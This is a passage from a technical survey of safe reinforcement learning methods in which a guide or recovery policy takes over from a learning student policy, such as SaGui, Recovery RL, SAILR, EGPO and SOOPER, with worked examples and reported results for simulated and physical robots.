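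*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) trains a safety policy only to recover and leaves exploration to the student. The safety policy is rewarded for being near a stable state, such as a balanced pole, and learns in simulation from a wide variety of starting positions. One of its critics predicts how close the system will come to failure at its worst future moment, because many safe steps could mask that moment in a sum over time. The safety policy then steps in when needed while the student, a second policy, learns to reach goals.

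They tested this on a simulated cart-pole and a simulated drone, and reported far fewer failures than with ordinary goal-based learning. The method assumes that the physics is the same everywhere, so a drone that can recover in one place can recover in another. A gust of wind in one corner of a building would violate this assumption. SaGui's mapping relies on the same kind of premise, but leaves out the goal instead of the drone's location.

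*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) calls it "extremely inefficient" to explore every safe policy without considering the objective, and its algorithm explores only where doing so could improve performance. This criticism is strongest when the task is already known. A guide for many unknown tasks has no objective to narrow its search, and places irrelevant to one task may matter in another.

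## Passing control from the guide to the student

SaGui's guide can move around the floor safely, but it has never observed a goal. The student has to learn to reach one. To help it, Yang and colleagues add a bonus to the student's reward for actions that the guide would be likely to take. This is a form of policy distillation, in which one policy learns to imitate another. They also let the guide control the robot part of the time.

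### A reward for imitating the guide

At each step, the student receives the task reward $r$ and two extra terms:

$$r' = r + \omega \ln \frac{\pi_G(a \mid \Xi(s))}{\pi_S(a \mid s)} - \alpha \ln \pi_S(a \mid s) .$$

Here $\pi_G$ is the guide, $\pi_S$ is the student and $\Xi$ is the mapping that deletes the goal from the state. Averaged over the student's actions, the logarithm of the ratio is minus the KL divergence of the student from the guide, so the student loses reward as it departs from the guide. The last term rewards random behaviour, which helps the student explore. Splitting the first logarithm and collecting the parts that contain $\pi_S$ gives

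$$r' = r + \omega \ln \pi_G(a \mid \Xi(s)) - (\alpha + \omega) \ln \pi_S(a \mid s) .$$

SAC-Lagrangian already includes a reward for randomness and adjusts its weight to keep the policy's entropy above a set minimum. Yang and colleagues therefore leave the last term to the algorithm and change only the reward:

$$r'' = r + \lambda \ln \pi_G(a \mid \Xi(s)) .$$

They have also replaced $\omega$ with $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier on the student's cost. Suppose that near a hazard the guide turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.11 and −2.30, so at $\lambda = 2$ the student loses $2 \times (2.30 - 0.11) \approx 4.4$ more reward by turning right than by turning left. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the difference is 0.22. The student therefore has a strong incentive to act like the guide while its predicted cost is over the limit, and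 a weaker one once it is safe.

The reward for randomness affects what the student imitates. Without it, the student would do best by turning left every time, which would give an average bonus of $-0.11\lambda$, compared with $-0.33\lambda$ for copying the guide's 90–10 split. With a full KL penalty, an exact copy would be best. SaGui falls between these two cases because the algorithm adjusts the weight on randomness to meet an entropy target instead of setting it to $\alpha + \lambda$.

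The pull toward the guide doesn't fade completely if the best policy for the task uses the whole cost allowance, because $\lambda$ then has to stay above zero to hold the student at the limit. At $\lambda = 0.5$, an action that the guide takes 1% of the time would carry a lasting penalty of 2.3, even if it were safe and led straight to the goal. The multiplier also depends on the student's safety critic, whose estimates are poor in the first episodes.

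### Two rules for handing over control

Imitation takes time to work, so Yang and colleagues also let the guide act. They compare two rules.

Under linear decay, the probability that the guide acts starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each round of training. At first, the algorithm chooses at random which policy acts at every step. As training goes on, it more often chooses only once per episode, and the chosen policy acts for the whole episode.

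Under the control switch, the student starts every episode. After the first step with a positive cost, the guide takes over for the rest of the episode.

Linear decay requires the engineer to guess how quickly the student will improve. Suppose the guide averages 4 unsafe steps per episode, the limit is 5, and one draw decides who controls each episode. If the guide acts with probability $p$, the average cost stays within the limit only if the student's own average is at most

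$$\frac{5 - 4p}{1 - p} .$$

The student can average up to 14 unsafe steps per episode without breaking the limit when the guide controls 90% of episodes, but only 6 when the guide controls half. A student that still averages 29 would break the limit as soon as the guide's share fell below 96%, and the share keeps falling on schedule whether or not the student has improved. With the switch, the guide takes over at the student's first unsafe step, so a worse student loses control sooner.

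### What the switch can promise

The student has no cost before its first unsafe step, so the average cost of an episode under the switch is

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = q\,(1 + G),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the student has an unsafe step at all and $G$ is the average cost that the guide adds after taking over. If the first event costs 1 and the guide then adds 3, the total is 4, which is within a limit of 5. If the limit is 0, the episode has already broken it by the time the guide takes over. The switch can therefore protect a budget for minor errors, but it cannot prevent an accident that must never happen.

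The total cost can also exceed the budget if the guide needs all of it. With a budget of 5, a first event that costs 1 and a guide that adds 5 after taking over bring the total to 6. Yang and colleagues argue that the budget already accounts for the first event, because they train the guide to keep its predicted total cost within the limit, and that prediction includes the cost of the current step. But, as with the transfer theorem, an average within the limit doesn't guarantee that the cost stays within it from every state in which the guide may take over. The student may hand over the robot at a speed or angle that never occurred in the guide's training.

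When the guide can take over from the student, a low average number of unsafe steps is weak evidence that the student is safe alone. A student that would take 29 unsafe steps by itself may average only 4, because the guide cuts short the student's part of each episode. Before removing the guide, an engineer has to find out what the student does when it keeps control after a mistake.

### Learning from data the student did not generate

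With this switch, the guide produces most of the data early in training. If a student's 29 unsafe steps were spread evenly over an episode of 1,000 steps, the first would come at about step 33, and the guide would take over for the remaining 97% of the episode. Yang and colleagues store the two policies' data separately and draw 75% of each training batch from the student's own steps, so at this stage the student learns mostly from the small amount of data it collected itself.

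They also weight each of the guide's steps by a clipped importance ratio:

$$I(s,a) = \min\!\Big(\max\!\Big(\frac{\pi_S(a \mid s)}{\pi_G(a \mid \Xi(s))},\; 0.1\Big),\; 2\Big) .$$

The student's own steps have a weight of 1. Training a neural network on its own predictions can diverge if most of the data come from a different policy, and the ratio gives less weight to actions the student would rarely take.

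Suppose that near the hazard the guide turns left 90% of the time, while the student turns left or right with equal probability. The guide's left turns get a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$. Its right turns would get $0.5/0.1 = 5$, but the clip reduces this to 2. Right turns make up 10% of the guide's data and 29% after weighting, compared with the student's 50%. Without the clip, the weighted share would be 50%, but a few rare actions with huge weights could dominate training.

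The ratio corrects for the guide's choice of actions but not for the states it visits. If the guide never goes near the goal, the student cannot learn what happens there from the guide's data, however it is weighted. The critics also predict the value of a given action when the student chooses the next one, so the ratio mainly determines which examples they fit most closely. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, use the same clipped ratio and describe it as a weighting factor, not an unbiased correction.

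### SaGui's results in the target tasks

Yang and colleagues tested SaGui in three navigation layouts built with Safety Gym, a simulation toolkit from Ray and colleagues. In the static layout, a simple robot must reach a fixed goal past one fixed hazard. In the semi-dynamic layout, a car-like robot faces four fixed hazards and four fixed, fragile vases, but the goal moves between episodes. The dynamic layout has eight hazards and a vase, and everything moves between episodes. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

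Each method was trained ten times with different random seeds, and its average episode cost was plotted against the limit. In the table, "safe" means this average stayed within the limit.

| Method | Safe throughout training? | Student at the end, acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| SaGui with the switch | yes, in all three layouts | safe and effective in all three |
| SaGui with linear decay | no, in the two harder layouts | worse, especially in the two harder layouts |
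| EGPO | yes, in all three layouts | not safe |
| Constrained algorithms from scratch | no | safe in the two simpler layouts |
| The same algorithms after pre-training | no | little better than from scratch, sometimes worse |

In EGPO, an expert takes over from the student. Here the expert had already learned the target task, so EGPO's acting policy earned high rewards from the beginning. SaGui with the switch soon reached similar performance, even though its guide had no information about the goal.

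The pre-trained algorithms started from a policy trained with the guide's auxiliary reward, and had the advantage of using the same observations as the target task during pre-training. Their poor results show why SaGui keeps the guide frozen, since updates for a new task can erase the behaviour that made a policy safe. Only CPO, which limits the size of each policy update, was a clear success, improving greatly with pre-training in the static layout.

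Other experiments found the same weakness. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to medium performance, then continued its training with a new critic. Performance fell because the policy was learning from the untrained critic's inaccurate value estimates. Keeping the old critic may not solve the problem. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning both a policy and its critics after offline training often gave poor results and sometimes failed completely.

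Yang and colleagues then changed one part of SaGui at a time in the static layout. Training was safe when only the guide gathered data, but the student didn't learn a safe, effective policy. A student that gathered all the data itself eventually became safe but exceeded the limit early in training. The imitation bonus alone therefore works too slowly to keep the first episodes safe, so the guide has to take control.

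Replacing the adaptive weight on imitation with a fixed weight, or with one that declined on a schedule, made the student learn the task more slowly but did not affect safety. Yang and colleagues credit distillation for the safety of the final student, because EGPO does not use distillation and its student was unsafe. But EGPO differs from SaGui in other ways too, and they did not test SaGui with the imitation weight set to zero.

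Testing the student also carries a safety risk. After every round of training, Yang and colleagues ran 100 test episodes with the student acting alone, for a total of 5,000 to 15,000 episodes per training run. Accidents in these tests do not count towards the acting policy's cost. On a physical robot, the tests would bring back many of the early accidents that the switch is supposed to prevent. An engineer could instead track how often the guide has to take over, and leave the student in control after a mistake only once such mistakes are rare.

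### Guides that play the opening

In jump-start reinforcement learning, introduced by Uchendu and colleagues, the guide controls the first $h$ steps of each episode and the student controls the rest. At first, $h$ covers almost the whole episode. It shrinks each time their combined performance passes a threshold, until the student controls the whole episode.

Handing control from the guide to the student is meant to make rewards easier to find. Suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct presses in a row, with two buttons to choose from each time. Pressing at random takes about a million attempts on average. If a guide can bring the lock to its last stage, the student finds the final button in about two attempts, then works backwards through the earlier stages, for about 40 attempts in total. Uchendu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With simple random exploration, the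 number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With jump-starting, it grows only polynomially, provided the guide reaches the states that the best policy would visit, even if it often chooses the wrong action there.

In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a medium-sized maze. Uchendu and colleagues trained a policy offline on recorded steps, then either fine-tuned it directly or used it as a guide for a million further steps. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

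| Recorded steps | Direct fine-tuning | Jump-start, $h$ shrinking | Jump-start, $h$ random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 16.7 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 32.8 | 86.7 | 56.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 87.8 |

The guide helped most when data were scarce. On a simulated grasping task with only 20 demonstrations, jump-starting raised another algorithm's success rate from 0% to 91%. Choosing $h$ at random worked about as well on the grasping tasks, which suggests much of the benefit comes from starting in useful places. A guide that could grasp any object also helped a student learn to grasp a particular one, though it helped less than a guide trained for that task.

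Jump-starting has no cost signal, and nothing takes over if the student gets into trouble. If a hazard lies between the wheeled robot and its goal, the guide at first steers the robot past it, and the student learns only the last few metres. When $h$ shrinks, the student has to get past the hazard with no experience of it. An engineer could require the average cost to be within the limit before $h$ shrinks, but the student's first attempts at each new stretch would still be unprotected. SaGui's guide would also be a weak choice for the opening part of each episode, because it ignores the goal and would leave the student in arbitrary places.

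Later variants also end the guide's role according to performance. In *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the guide controls a random number of opening steps, and the maximum number falls while performance is above a threshold. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) uses a large model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. The model provides only a suggested direction of movement, at a few steps per episode. It does so less often as the reward rises, and stops once the reward shows that the student is learning reliably.

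### An adaptive switch for lane changing

Huang and colleagues, one of whom is SaGui's first author, apply the switch to a simulated car changing lanes on a highway. As in SaGui, the guide trains without a task reward and the student has an imitation bonus weighted by $\lambda$. They mainly change the cost and the threshold for handing over control.

The cost measures how closely the car follows another vehicle. It is zero at a gap of 1.2 seconds or more and rises towards 1 as the gap closes. At 20 metres per second, a gap of 12 metres gives a cost of 0.5. The guide can therefore take over after a near miss, before a collision ends the episode. This makes the switch much more useful for preventing unacceptable accidents, provided a near miss comes first and leaves enough time to react.

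The guide takes over when the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which changes after each round of training:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.5\,(\rho^* - \hat\rho) .$$

Here $\hat\rho$ is the recent share of steps that the guide controlled, and $\rho^*$ is a reference share, which worked best at 5%. The algorithm also keeps the threshold $\tau$ between zero and a set maximum. If the guide has recently controlled 1% of steps, $\tau$ rises by 0.02 and the student gets more freedom.

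This rule can reinforce itself. A higher threshold means fewer takeovers even if the student drives as before, and fewer takeovers raise the threshold again. Once the share falls below the reference, the threshold may climb to its maximum even if the student becomes no safer. Basing the rule on the student's average cost would avoid this problem.

In medium traffic, the guide acting alone and the final student each crashed in 1% of test episodes, but the student did the task much better, earning a reward of 47.3 compared with the guide's 30.4. A student that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned from the guide's policy crashed in 3% of episodes and earned 44.6.

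They also built the method up from a basic version with a fixed takeover rule. The crash rates below are for the trained student at three traffic densities.

| Version | Episodes with a crash | Average cost, medium traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed takeover rule only | 34–39% | 0.75 |
| With the clipped ratio | 13–24% | 0.44 |
| With the imitation bonus as well | 6–9% | 0.28 |
| With the adaptive threshold as well | 1–2% | 0.11 |

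Adding the imitation bonus made the student safer, which supplies some of the evidence missing from the SaGui experiments. However, the bonus's effect overlaps with that of the method's other parts. Removing only the bonus from the full method raised the average cost in medium traffic from 0.11 to 0.19, but the crash rate rose only from 1% to 2%. The tables give no spread between runs, so a difference that small could be chance.

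The student's advantage narrowed when Huang and colleagues tested the policies in traffic replayed from recordings of a real highway. The student crashed in 9% of episodes, compared with 10% for the fine-tuned policy and 11% for EGPO. Some of these crashes may be due to the test, because replayed cars do not brake or swerve to avoid the student.

Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the acting policy's return can differ from the guide's. With their discount factor of 0.99 and five possible actions, the bound is smaller than the largest possible difference in return only if takeovers remove more than about 99.4% of the difference between the two policies' actions. The bound doesn't cover safety cost, and they don't claim a formal safety guarantee.

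### Handing over before the budget runs out

A switch that responds to the first unsafe step ignores how much of the budget is left. In SaGui's dynamic layout, the student loses control after one unsafe step even though the limit is 25. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, base the decision on the budget instead. Their method, SOOPER, lets the student take its proposed action only if

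$$\text{cost so far} + \text{predicted cost if the guide then takes over} < d .$$

The prediction comes from a learned model of the environment and is deliberately pessimistic, with a penalty added where the model is uncertain. If the limit is 5, a student that has taken one unsafe step keeps control when the predicted cost is 3, because the total is 4. After a second unsafe step, the total with the same prediction would be 5, so the guide acts. If the limit is 0, the total is never below the limit, so the guide acts throughout.

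Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode. They assume that the guide is safe under every model of the environment consistent with the initial knowledge, and that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are correct. In their experiments, SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks in which the physics had changed since the guide's training. On a real remote-controlled race car, the final policy's reward was about twice the guide's.

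The student practises in the learned model, where an episode ends whenever the guide would have taken over. The student then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the guide would have earned from there, so it has a reason to avoid a takeover only if it can safely do better than the guide. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) also bases takeovers on predicted cost, but its recovery policy replaces single risky actions instead of following a budget for the episode.

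A budget rule gives the student more freedom if the guide uses little of the budget. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) discusses OptPess-LP, an earlier algorithm that learns from a known safe policy without exceeding the limit on expected cost. The bound on the reward it loses while learning is inversely proportional to the gap between the limit and the safe policy's cost. If the limit is 5, the bound is four times as large for a guide with an average cost of 4 as for one with an average cost of 1, because the gap is 1 instead of 4. SaGui's wide-ranging guide may therefore help the student explore but leave it less room for mistakes.

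## Guides that take over when danger is predicted

SaGui's switch hands control to the guide after the student's first unsafe step, which is too late if that step is a fall or a collision. Four methods from 2020 and 2021 instead intervene when they predict danger. Each has a trigger, which determines whether to reject the student's proposed action, and a fallback, which determines what the robot does instead.

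### Four triggers and their fallbacks

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces SQRL, which trains a safety critic in a source task where failures do little harm, then uses it to filter actions in the target task. A violation is scored as 1 and ends the episode, so the critic's output $Q^c(s,a)$ is the chance of a future violation, discounted so that later ones count for less. SQRL removes every action whose predicted risk is above a threshold and lets the student choose among the rest. If none of the sampled actions passes, the student takes the least risky one.

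*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the same trigger but a separate fallback. A recovery policy, trained only to lower the predicted risk, replaces the rejected action with one of its own.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method that compares the student's proposed action with the one a baseline policy would take. The baseline takes over only if the student's action is riskier by more than a set margin.

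In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (EGPO), Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) assume an expert that already drives well. The expert takes over whenever it would have been unlikely to choose the student's action, so EGPO can trigger a takeover without predicting cost.

In the formulas below, $\pi_G$ is the guide, meaning the baseline in SAILR and the expert in EGPO.

| Method | Rejects the student's action $a$ if | What the robot does instead |
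|---|---|---|
| SQRL | $Q^c(s,a) > \varepsilon$ | another of the student's actions that passes |
| Recovery RL | $Q^c(s,a) > \varepsilon$ | the recovery policy's action |
| SAILR | $Q^c(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_G}[Q^c(s,a')] > \eta$ | the baseline's action |
| EGPO | $\pi_G(a \mid s) < \eta$ | the expert's action |

Suppose that a wheeled robot is approaching a hazard zone at speed and can go straight on, turn left or brake.

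| Action | Student's probability | Guide's probability | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Turn left | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The student proposes going straight on. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the four methods respond differently:

- **SQRL** rejects the action. The student's remaining probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, are 0.75 for turning left and 0.25 for braking, with an average risk of 0.165.
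- **Recovery RL** also rejects it, and the recovery policy brakes, with a risk of 0.12.
- **SAILR** lets the robot go straight on. The guide's own average risk is 0.177, so the student's action is only 0.063 worse. At $\eta = 0.05$ the guide would take over.
- **EGPO** rejects the action because the guide would choose it only 5% of the time. The guide then acts, most likely by turning left.

The example uses the same risks for all the methods. In reality, each critic predicts risk under a different policy after the first action, so their predictions would differ.

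Although SAILR seems lax here, its rule makes more sense when the fallback cannot reduce the risk much. Suppose the floor is slippery and the actions' risks are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Every action now exceeds the threshold used by SQRL and Recovery RL, so the student never controls the action. The guide's own risk is 0.337, so SAILR leaves the student in control. Wagener and colleagues argue that a threshold on risk alone is too conservative in such states. However, SAILR limits risk only relative to the baseline, so a student with an unsafe baseline may be just as unsafe.

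### How much risk the triggers permit

Wagener and colleagues prove that, if the critic never underestimates risk, the acting policy's discounted chance of a violation is at most

$$\text{the baseline's predicted chance} + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma} .$$

The bound divides the margin by $1-\gamma$ because the student may take a slightly riskier action at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a margin of 0.1 would add 10 to a quantity that cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. For the bound to limit the extra risk to five percentage points, the margin has to be 0.0005 or less.

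EGPO's bound is based on the expert's reliability. If the expert's chance of an unsafe action is at most 1 in 10,000, then an action it takes at least 10% of the time can be unsafe at most 1 time in 1,000, because otherwise that action alone would push the expert over its limit. Peng and colleagues assume this reliability in every state, including states that only the student would drive into, but an expert that takes over when the car is a metre from a wall cannot be that reliable.

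### What the student learns from a takeover

During a takeover, the robot carries out an action that the student didn't choose. If the student learns from that action, it gets no feedback on its own proposal and may keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the data. If the student proposed going straight on and the recovery policy braked, they record "straight on" in the student's data, with the result of braking. Without this relabelling, the method rarely completed its task.

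With relabelling, the student learns as if the recovery policy were part of its environment. Heading straight at a hazard appears to stop the robot without damage. The student may avoid proposing such actions because they slow it down, but its reward doesn't reflect their danger. An engineer who later removes the recovery policy therefore can't assume that the student is safe alone.

SAILR is designed so that its guide, a baseline policy, can be removed after training. When the baseline takes over, the student's training data end with a reward of −1, as if the episode had stopped there. A student that learns to avoid takeovers can then act without the baseline, and Wagener and colleagues extend their safety bound to this case, with an extra term for imperfect learning. The student always has some way to avoid the penalty, because the least risky action is at least as safe as the baseline's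 average and their rule therefore always allows at least one action. They report that, in simulated robot tasks, SAILR had only a small fraction as many unsafe training episodes as standard constrained methods.

EGPO's student could earn a high reward by driving badly, because the expert would then do the driving. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues limit the number of takeovers with a Lagrange multiplier. An ordinary multiplier tends to overshoot, so theirs also responds to the current excess and to how fast it is changing. Where the expert has taken over, training lowers the estimated value of the student's actions and raises the estimated value of the expert's. They tested EGPO in a driving simulator with dense traffic and obstacles, and report that it was safer than the alternatives during and after training.

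The SaGui experiments used a simplified version of EGPO for comparison. Yang and colleagues replaced the limit on takeovers with their own limit on cost and stopped minimising takeovers. Once the student began to act unsafely, the expert could keep control until the end of the episode. The student was unsafe at the end of the comparison, but because of these changes, that result is weak evidence against EGPO as Peng and colleagues designed it.

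### Missed dangers and needless takeovers

A trigger can accept a dangerous action or reject a harmless one. Suppose a student proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of which would lead to a violation, and an imperfect critic scores them all.

| Threshold | Dangers missed | Needless takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 5 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 prevents eight violations but adds 240 needless takeovers, so it is worthwhile only if one violation is worse than 30 needless takeovers. If a violation is twice as bad as a needless takeover, 0.5 is the best of the three thresholds. No threshold removes both kinds of error, and only a better critic can reduce one without increasing the other.

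Srinivasan and colleagues tested how the threshold affected a simulated agent that could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer detour. The agent took the detour with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. In another task, where a robot hand had to rotate a cube, SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method but performed worse than an agent without a safety critic. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the filter as overly cautious in this task.

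Needless takeovers are also harder to correct than missed dangers. A missed danger leads to a violation, which the critic can learn from. But if the guide blocks a harmless action every time, the robot never collects the evidence that would show the action is safe.

The threshold also controls how early the warning comes. SQRL's default discount factor for risk is 0.7 and its default threshold is 0.1. A fall that is certain to happen in six steps has a predicted risk of $0.7^6 = 0.12$, which triggers the filter, but a fall seven steps away has a predicted risk of 0.08, which doesn't. The same calculation with Recovery RL's settings gives between two and eight steps of warning, depending on the task. The filter can therefore allow an action that is certain to lead to an accident if the accident is far enough away, so a threshold of 0.1 does not limit the chance of an accident to 10%.

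A timely warning doesn't prevent a violation if the recovery policy then fails. Thananjeyan and colleagues counted how many of Recovery RL's remaining violations happened while the recovery policy was already in control. In a simulated task of pulling a block from a group without toppling any, the share was 95% or more, so the critic had nearly always triggered the recovery policy before the violation. With an extra moving obstacle, the share was 27% or 55%, depending on the type of recovery policy. On a physical surgical robot it was zero, so the critic had failed to predict the danger before any of the violations. A high share can still partly reflect errors by the critic, because this measure counts a late warning as a failure of the recovery policy.

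### The results of SQRL and Recovery RL

SQRL was an early test of carrying a safety critic into a new task. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at 0.3 metres per second, then raised the target to 0.4. SQRL's robot fell about 5% of the time while learning, and a robot prepared the same way but without the critic fell about three times as often. In the lava task, SQRL's fall rate was 1%.

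The proof that every policy stays below the threshold assumes an exact critic that has already covered every state and action in the target task. It also assumes that any action that can cause an immediate failure does so with a probability above the threshold. This excludes actions with a small chance of immediate failure, even though those risks can add up over many steps.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations during training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times the next best method's in six simulated tasks, and about 3 times in the physical one, where they ran each method three times. This ratio, like the one Zhang and Guo used to compare SSkP with Recovery RL, can rise because the robot succeeds more or because it commits fewer violations. Separate counts show that Recovery RL was among the safest methods on all six simulated tasks. Most of the other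 methods used the same pre-trained critic but trained a single policy to balance reward against risk, so the comparison supports using separate policies for the two.

### Why a safety critic needs examples of failure

If no recorded step has a cost, a critic can fit the data perfectly by predicting zero cost everywhere, and such a critic never triggers a takeover.

Thananjeyan and colleagues caused violations on purpose to collect data for pre-training Recovery RL's critic and recovery policy. In the navigation tasks, they placed the robot at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the block task, they added noise to the controls near the blocks, and 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps contained a violation. Recovery RL still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps, but its performance fell sharply with fewer. Pre-training these two components mattered more than updating them during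 the task.

On the physical robot, 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained a violation. Those collisions don't appear in the training results, but they count toward the total harm, as do the accidents in a guide's own training.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used far more data for pre-training, two million steps in total. Half came from training an agent that ignored safety, and half from random actions. They added the random half because the first agent's failures tended to be similar, and a critic trained on only one kind of crash may miss the others. They also kept only the last 100 steps before each violation. If the two million steps are what remained after this filtering, the data contain at least 20,000 violations. Collecting that many would be practical in a simulator but not on most physical robots.

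### Dead ends

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 24 metres ahead and the car can't steer around it, the car will hit it within two seconds whatever the driver does. Zhang and colleagues call such a state a dead end. A guide has to take over before the car enters a dead end, but it can wait until the last moment when the crash is still avoidable.

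Their method, DEA-RRL, changes what the critic predicts. They argue that Recovery RL's critic predicts what happens if the student continues, so a poor student makes safe states look dangerous. Thananjeyan and colleagues define that critic for the mixture of student and recovery policy, but the student's mistakes can still affect it. DEA-RRL's critic predicts what happens if the recovery policy acts from the next step onwards. With a perfect recovery policy and no randomness, the predicted risk is zero in every state from which the robot can still escape.

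If a dead end always leads to a violation within $H$ steps, Zhang and colleagues prove that a threshold of $\gamma^H$ keeps the robot out of dead ends. For the car, at ten steps per second, $H$ is about 25. The threshold is 0.07 at $\gamma = 0.9$, but about 0.0001 at $\gamma = 0.7$, which is too small for a neural network to estimate reliably. With SQRL's default settings, even a perfect critic of this kind would signal danger only 0.6 seconds before the crash.

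The proof assumes there is no randomness. Suppose that each of the student's actions has a 4% chance of causing a violation, even if the recovery policy acts immediately afterwards. Each action passes a threshold of 0.05, but after 20 of them the chance of a violation is 56%. A critic that accounts for the student's future actions would include this accumulated risk.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on five simulated navigation tasks, ending each episode at the first violation. They chose the thresholds so that Recovery RL and DEA-RRL would be about equally safe during training.

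| Task | Training violations, no guide | Training violations, Recovery RL | Training violations, DEA-RRL | Return, no guide | Return, Recovery RL | Return, DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static layout | 1,642 | 311 | 119 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Dynamic layout | 3,330 | 92 | 86 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 20.8 |
| Point robot | 12,375 | 408 | 236 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 14.1 |
| Car | 14,850 | 1,006 | 786 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 15.4 |
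| Four-legged robot | 31,450 | 546 | 706 | 17.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Both guides prevented most of the violations. DEA-RRL's main advantage over Recovery RL is its return, which was far higher on three tasks and about the same on the other two. Its safety record is mixed. It had more training violations than Recovery RL with the four-legged robot, and its final policy for the car had a violation rate of 9.1% in tests, compared with 4.3% for Recovery RL's.

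The recovery policy and its critic do not depend on the goal, so Zhang and colleagues also attached them to policies that had never trained with a guide. On the point-robot task, the guide reduced an unconstrained policy's violation rate from 75% to zero and its return from 12.6 to 10.6, while controlling 28% of the steps. Recovery RL's guide controlled 55% of the steps, with a violation rate of 12% and a return of 5.5. For the four-legged robot, DEA-RRL's guide reduced violations from 91% to 0.2%, but only by controlling 78% of the steps. These tests paired the guide with new policies on the same tasks that had supplied its data, so they do not show that it would detect new hazards.

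### A safe guide that is poor at the task

The fallback in SQRL, Recovery RL and DEA-RRL only has to avoid violations, and the student can learn the task from its own steps. SAILR's baseline doesn't need to earn a high reward either. The student can lose return if the best policy for the task would trigger takeovers. Wagener and colleagues bound this loss by $2P/(1-\gamma)$, where $P$ is the discounted probability of such a takeover. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $P$ at 1%, the loss is at most 2 out of a maximum return of 100, plus whatever the student loses through imperfect learning.

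EGPO depends much more on the expert's skill. If the expert almost never takes the best action in a state, the trigger rejects that action every time, and the student never experiences its result. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) argues that in earlier methods where a teacher takes over, the teacher's performance limits how good the data-gathering policy can be.

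The paper's own method, TS2C, compares expected values instead of actions. Let $Q^r(s,a)$ be the total reward that the guide's critic predicts if the robot takes action $a$ and the guide acts afterwards. A rule of this kind hands control to the guide if

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_G}[Q^r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_S}[Q^r(s,a)] > \varepsilon ,$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student. Return to the wheeled robot on the dry floor, and suppose the predicted rewards, with a deduction for collisions already included, are 10 for going straight on, 6 for turning left and 2 for braking. The guide's expected reward is 5.8 and the student's is 8.0, so the student keeps control. EGPO would block the student's preferred action simply because the guide rarely takes it.

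According to the paper, TS2C removes the upper limit while keeping a lower bound on performance and safety. The paper also reports that its students learned efficiently and safely from teachers of varying quality. But comparing total reward prevents accidents only if the reward penalises them heavily enough. In the example, the student keeps control even though its preferred action is the most dangerous of the three. The rule also requires choosing a penalty, a difficulty that a separate cost limit was meant to avoid.

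Among the methods of 2025 and 2026, *Failure-Aware RL* stays close to Recovery RL's design, while Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER does the most to address an imperfect guide. Its budget rule depends only on cost, not on how often the guide takes an action. With a cost limit of 0.2 and no cost so far, SOOPER would block the wheeled robot from going straight on, at a predicted cost of 0.24, but allow a left turn, at 0.18, even if the guide rarely turned left. If model uncertainty added 0.03 to each prediction, SOOPER would block the left turn too. A guide trained elsewhere can therefore remain useful without being good at the new task, but the student can try more actions only as the model becomes more certain.

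## From the simulator to the physical system

The guides and safety critics in the last three sections mostly learned in a simulator what is dangerous. A real floor may be more slippery than a simulated one, and a real motor may be weaker. García and Fernández's parking car began to hit the wall when only the steering noise had changed, so a policy can become unsafe even if the task stays the same. SaGui's transfer theorem does not cover this case, because it requires the source task to reproduce the target's physics. Engineers need to know how much danger a simulator error can add and what they can do about it.

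### How small errors add up

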